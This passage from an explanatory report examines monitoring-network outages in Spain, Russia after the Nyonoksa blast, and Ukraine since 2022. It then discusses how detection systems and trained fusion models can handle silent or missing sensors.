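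Other equipment could have covered part of the gap. Malwarebytes' *Radioactivity monitoring and warning system hacked, disabled by attackers* (2022) describes ten regional and seven associated nodes that gave alternative access to the network, with fewer management functions. These would help if the control centre failed, but could not read a sensor whose own connection was down. Spain's nuclear regulator was also renewing its separate automatic network, which it expected to have 185 working stations by the end of 2021, according to the official gazette, BOE (2021). Plant operators also place dosimeters around their sites. These need no data link and can document a release, but they cannot warn of one because someone has to collect them to read the accumulated dose.

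The police gave no motive, and the accounts of the arrests include neither a reconnection date nor a verdict. The Record reports that the attackers entered the central computer to delete the program that managed the network, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that they attempted to.

### The Russian stations after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Over the next five days, five of the seven Russian air-sampling stations in the International Monitoring System, the test-ban treaty's network, stopped sending data to Vienna. Krzyzaniak's (2019) timeline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* gives the dates. The CTBTO published a simulation of the radioactive plume, and the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August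 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists when the plume would have reached each station.

| Station | Stopped transmitting | Simulated arrival of the plume |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 UTC |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 UTC |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 UTC |
| Bilibino | 13 August | 15–18 August, if at all |
| Peleduy | 13 August | Not given |

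According to *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019), the CTBTO noticed the first two losses itself and immediately contacted the stations. Their Russian operators reported communication and network problems. By 20 August, Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the data they had stored during the outage ("backfilling"), so their gap in transmission lasted about a week. The CTBTO did not announce that day the return of the three stations where the simulated arrival best matched the outage.

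Replacement data came from further away. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) names stations in Mongolia and northern China as the best remaining places to analyse the particles, but some of the evidence decays before it can travel that far. On 26 August, Russia's weather service reported four isotopes from the explosion, including strontium-91, which pointed to a nuclear reactor. Strontium-91 loses half its activity about every ten hours, so less than a ten-millionth of it would have remained when the simulated plume reached Ulaanbaatar, ten days after the explosion. Norway detected radioactive iodine near the Russian border, but its stations detect iodine six to eight times a year, and the authorities could not link this detection to the accident.

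Coincidence is a poor explanation for the outages. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. If each station had a hypothetical 1% chance of failing independently in a given week, five or more of the seven would fail in the same week about twice in a billion weeks.

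That calculation rules out separate faults but not a shared one. If a failure somewhere in Russia's data links could cut off five stations once in 1,000 weeks, it would be nearly half a million times as likely as separate faults coinciding. The pattern of outages is better evidence of a decision. The two stations that kept working, Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were away from the plume. If a shared fault had cut off five stations at random, the chance of it leaving exactly those two working would have been one in 21. This is suggestive, but analysts noticed the pattern after the event, and Bilibino and Peleduy fit it less well than the others.

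Michael Schöppner, a risk scientist in Vienna, told DW that the outages could indicate a deliberate shutdown. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to hide the engine's design. Reuters, in a report carried by The Fiji Times, considered the cause unclear and tampering unproven. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sharing the data was voluntary, which was hard to contest because the treaty is not in force. He also said that such accidents lay outside the CTBTO's mission. A deliberate shutdown is the most likely explanation, though nobody has published direct proof.

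An ordinary reliability figure would badly misrepresent this kind of outage. The probability of detecting an event depends on whether the station is working when it happens, so a station that transmits 99% of the time might still be useless for the one event its operator wants to hide.

### Ukraine's nuclear sites since 2022

Ukraine has lost data from radiation monitors, which measure the dose in the surroundings, and from safeguards instruments, such as surveillance cameras, which let the IAEA check from Vienna that nobody has diverted nuclear material.

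Safeguards data from Chornobyl stopped when Russian troops took the site in February 2022. The IAEA reported that the interruption lasted two months and that its technicians had begun to restore the link by upgrading the equipment and adding satellite channels. At the Zaporizhzhia plant, also under Russian control, the IAEA lost the safeguards connection from 30 May to 12 June 2022 and again from 25 June to 1 July. The agency and the plant's Ukrainian operator repaired the link, but IAEA director general Rafael Grossi insisted that inspectors still had to go to the site because they cannot do some essential checks remotely (Modern Power Systems, *Zaporizhzhia date link restored*).

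Radiation monitors around Zaporizhzhia have been harder to restore. Before the war, 14 stations stood within 30 kilometres of the plant. In June 2024, the plant told the IAEA's resident team that it had lost contact with one of them, about 16 kilometres to the south-west, after shelling and a fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports on destruction of radiation monitoring station near Zaporizhia NPP* adds that four of the 14 were then unavailable, and that fighting prevented the team from visiting the station to confirm the damage.

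The losses were far greater two years later. According to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*, the IAEA reported on 15 July 2026 that more than two-thirds of the off-site stations appeared not to be transmitting because of damage or power cuts. That would be at least ten stations if the total was still 14. Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP grid fragility worsens* reports that the agency inferred this from the data at its headquarters, and that its team then raised the issue of radiation protection with the plant.

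A station without electricity may work again when power is restored, but a burnt one needs replacing. Both look the same from Vienna, and missing data cannot establish who was responsible for particular damage.

In October 2025 the plant set up a backup emergency centre away from the site, because fighting had made the former one inaccessible. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Ukraine* states that the backup receives the same plant data as the centre in use. This protects against losing the control room, but it can't replace the readings from a radiation monitor that has stopped measuring.

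### Designing for silence

To recognise an outage, the fusion centre must distinguish "nothing detected" from "no message". Commonly, each sensor sends a short message at regular intervals to confirm that it is working, and the centre reports a fault when the messages stop.

The designer must choose how long a sensor can be silent before the centre reports a fault. Suppose 800 sensors each send a message every minute and the link loses 1% of them at random. The centre will make about 115 mistaken reports a day if it reports a fault after two missing messages in a row, and about one if it waits for three. Real links lose messages in bursts, so the true number would be higher. A three-minute delay is tolerable in a national radiation network, but not at a plant perimeter, which a runner can cross in seconds.

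Once the centre has identified a missing sensor, it can reweight the others. Under the Chair-Varshney rule, silence can have a weight just as a yes or a no does:

weight of silence = ln(P(silent, given a threat) / P(silent, given no threat))

If outages are unrelated to threats, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero, so the centre should leave the sensor out. But this may not restore any detection. A single yes has a likelihood ratio of 95, below the earlier threshold of 100, so the system still cannot raise an alarm when two sensors are missing. The operator has to lower the threshold to 95 or below and accept the remaining sensor's false alarm probability of 0.01.

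A sensor's silence is evidence of a threat if threats make silence more likely. Suppose a sensor is silent in 1% of ordinary hours and in 10% of hours with an intruder, who might cut its cable. Its silence then has a ratio of 10 and a weight of 2.3, between the −2.99 of a no and the 4.55 of a yes. If one cut cable has silenced two sensors, the centre should count the ratio of 10 only once. A yes from the third sensor then brings the total ratio to 950, which is enough for an alarm. Too few networks have been sabotaged to estimate the 10% from data, so it has to be based on someone's judgement of what an opponent would do.

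An extreme policy is to treat every loss of data from a station as an alarm. This suits a site where outages are rare and guards are close by. At Zaporizhzhia, where power cuts are common, it would require an emergency response whenever the grid failed.

A sensor that loses its link can also trigger an alarm locally, such as a siren at the site, but someone must be close enough to hear it. The alarm relies on that sensor's data alone, and at the sensor's usual threshold the false alarm probability is about 34 times that of the two-of-three rule. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, raising the threshold until the false alarm probabilities match would reduce the detection probability from 0.95 to about 0.70.

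Storing data during an outage preserves a record even if it arrives too late to act on, as the backfilled data from Peleduy and Bilibino did. This works only if the sensor still has power and keeps measuring. The fusion centre should run its detection software on the late data, marked with the original times, because a threat that passed during the outage may still be traceable. The operator also controls the stored data until they arrive. A signature added inside the station would reveal later changes to the data, but not whether the operator had chosen to turn off the air sampler.

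The last fallback is to rely on people, such as guards who watch a stretch of fence or inspectors who visit a site, until the sensors work again. An operator has to reserve those people in advance. If they depend on the same roads, power or ceasefire as the sensors, they may be unavailable for the same reason, as the IAEA's team was in June 2024.

### Learned fusion with sensors missing

A trained model may not handle a missing input well. It needs a number from every sensor, so the developer has to fill any gap. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) sets the missing data to zero and runs them through a model trained on complete data. A zero would be misleading for some detectors. Zero counts from a radiation detector indicate a fault, since there is always some background radiation, but a zero from an infrared beam sensor could mean that nobody has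 crossed the beam. A separate input that marks each sensor as present or absent removes the ambiguity.

The usual remedy is to remove sensors at random during training so that the model cannot depend on any one of them. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tests this on event detection with eight sensors. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

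| Sensors lost, of eight | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, sensors removed in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| Seven | 0.543 | 0.586 |

The training did not measurably reduce performance when all the sensors worked, and it recovered most of the performance lost when half were missing. It hardly helped when only one sensor was left, because training cannot replace the missing measurements.

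An AUC of 0.982 also does not guarantee a high detection probability when false alarms must be rare. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would correspond to a detection probability of about 74% at a false alarm probability of 0.01, but only about 32% at the two-of-three rule's 0.000298. At that lower false alarm probability, the ordinary model's AUC of 0.741 would correspond to less than 1%. The improvement is real, but a nuclear operator would need the detection probability at a stated false alarm probability, which AUC does not give.

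Tests on other tasks also found sizeable losses. *MuteBench* (2026) compares six fusion designs on nine data sets, most of them from medical and wearable sensors. "Mixture of experts" designs, which send each case to specialised parts of the model, were the most fragile in 16 of 18 comparisons. With half the types of input missing, they lost between 0.014 and 0.113 of AUC, depending on the data set. Larger models were not noticeably more robust. The AUC of one model, trained with up to 40% of its inputs removed, fell from 0.956 to 0.864 when half were missing.

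For self-driving cars, *MambaFusion* (2026) removed sensors during training with a probability of 15%. The model kept 85.2% of its average precision at finding objects without its camera, and 67.3% without lidar. It therefore still matters which sensor is protected or duplicated, even after such training. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, the car study with three decoders, removed the camera in a third of the training cases and lidar in another third, but only while training the router, so that the router would learn to choose a decoder that doesn't need the missing sensor.

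Randomly removing sensors during training rarely simulates a large outage. If a developer removed each of eight sensors independently with a 15% chance, only about 2% of training cases would lack four or more, and about one in 86,000 would have exactly one sensor left. The 2025 segmentation benchmark also assumes that sensors fail independently. In Spain, Russia and Ukraine, sensors failed in groups, so a developer should also remove all the sensors that share a link, a power supply or an operator.

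Some models try to identify failed sensors before combining their data. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a system for drones, trains a separate program to classify each input as normal or failed, and discards the failed ones. In training, its developers simulated failure by blacking out the whole image, which is about the easiest kind to recognise. A display stuck on its last value, like the public map of Chornobyl, would be harder. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that including data from a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one good sensor alone. Its method gives unreliable camera data less weight. Under sensor failures it lost 1.2 points of accuracy, compared with about 5 for an earlier model.

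A model can have high average accuracy even when it has completely stopped working. In *Senti-iFusion* (2025), a study of software that classifies the mood of recorded speech, one older model gave nearly every sample the same label when 90% of its inputs were missing. Its accuracy still looked high because that label was common. A threat detector that had lost all its sensors could look accurate in the same way, like the hypothetical missile-warning program that always reports "no attack".

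### Telephone calls, patrols and motives

Software could have done some of what people did during these outages. It can count missing stations, request data from a second network and compare the times of outages with a simulated plume. It could also have made the CTBTO's telephone or email enquiry in August 2019, but it could not easily have judged the reply. That reply, "communication and network issues", would normally close a maintenance ticket. People doubted it because they knew that Russia operated the stations, that the accident involved a secret weapon and that the outages followed the plume.

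The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, then publicized the outage and the simulation. Two stations resumed within about two days of his message. The publicity may have contributed, but the operators never said so, and Zerbo thanked them for excellent cooperation.

In Spain, restoring the links alone would have left the attackers free to cut them again. Police took a year to find the attackers, in an investigation that included searches and seized devices. At Zaporizhzhia, people negotiated access, talked to plant staff and tried to visit a burnt station, which also took time. A guard at a fence would need an answer in seconds, so human checking that takes two days, as it did for the Vienna analysts, or a year, as it did for the Spanish police, is of no use there.

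People can also cause the outage. The Spanish suspects had been trusted to keep the network running, and their expertise made the attack easier. An operator can limit this risk by cancelling a contractor's access as soon as the work ends and by requiring a second person to approve any command that disconnects many sensors at once.
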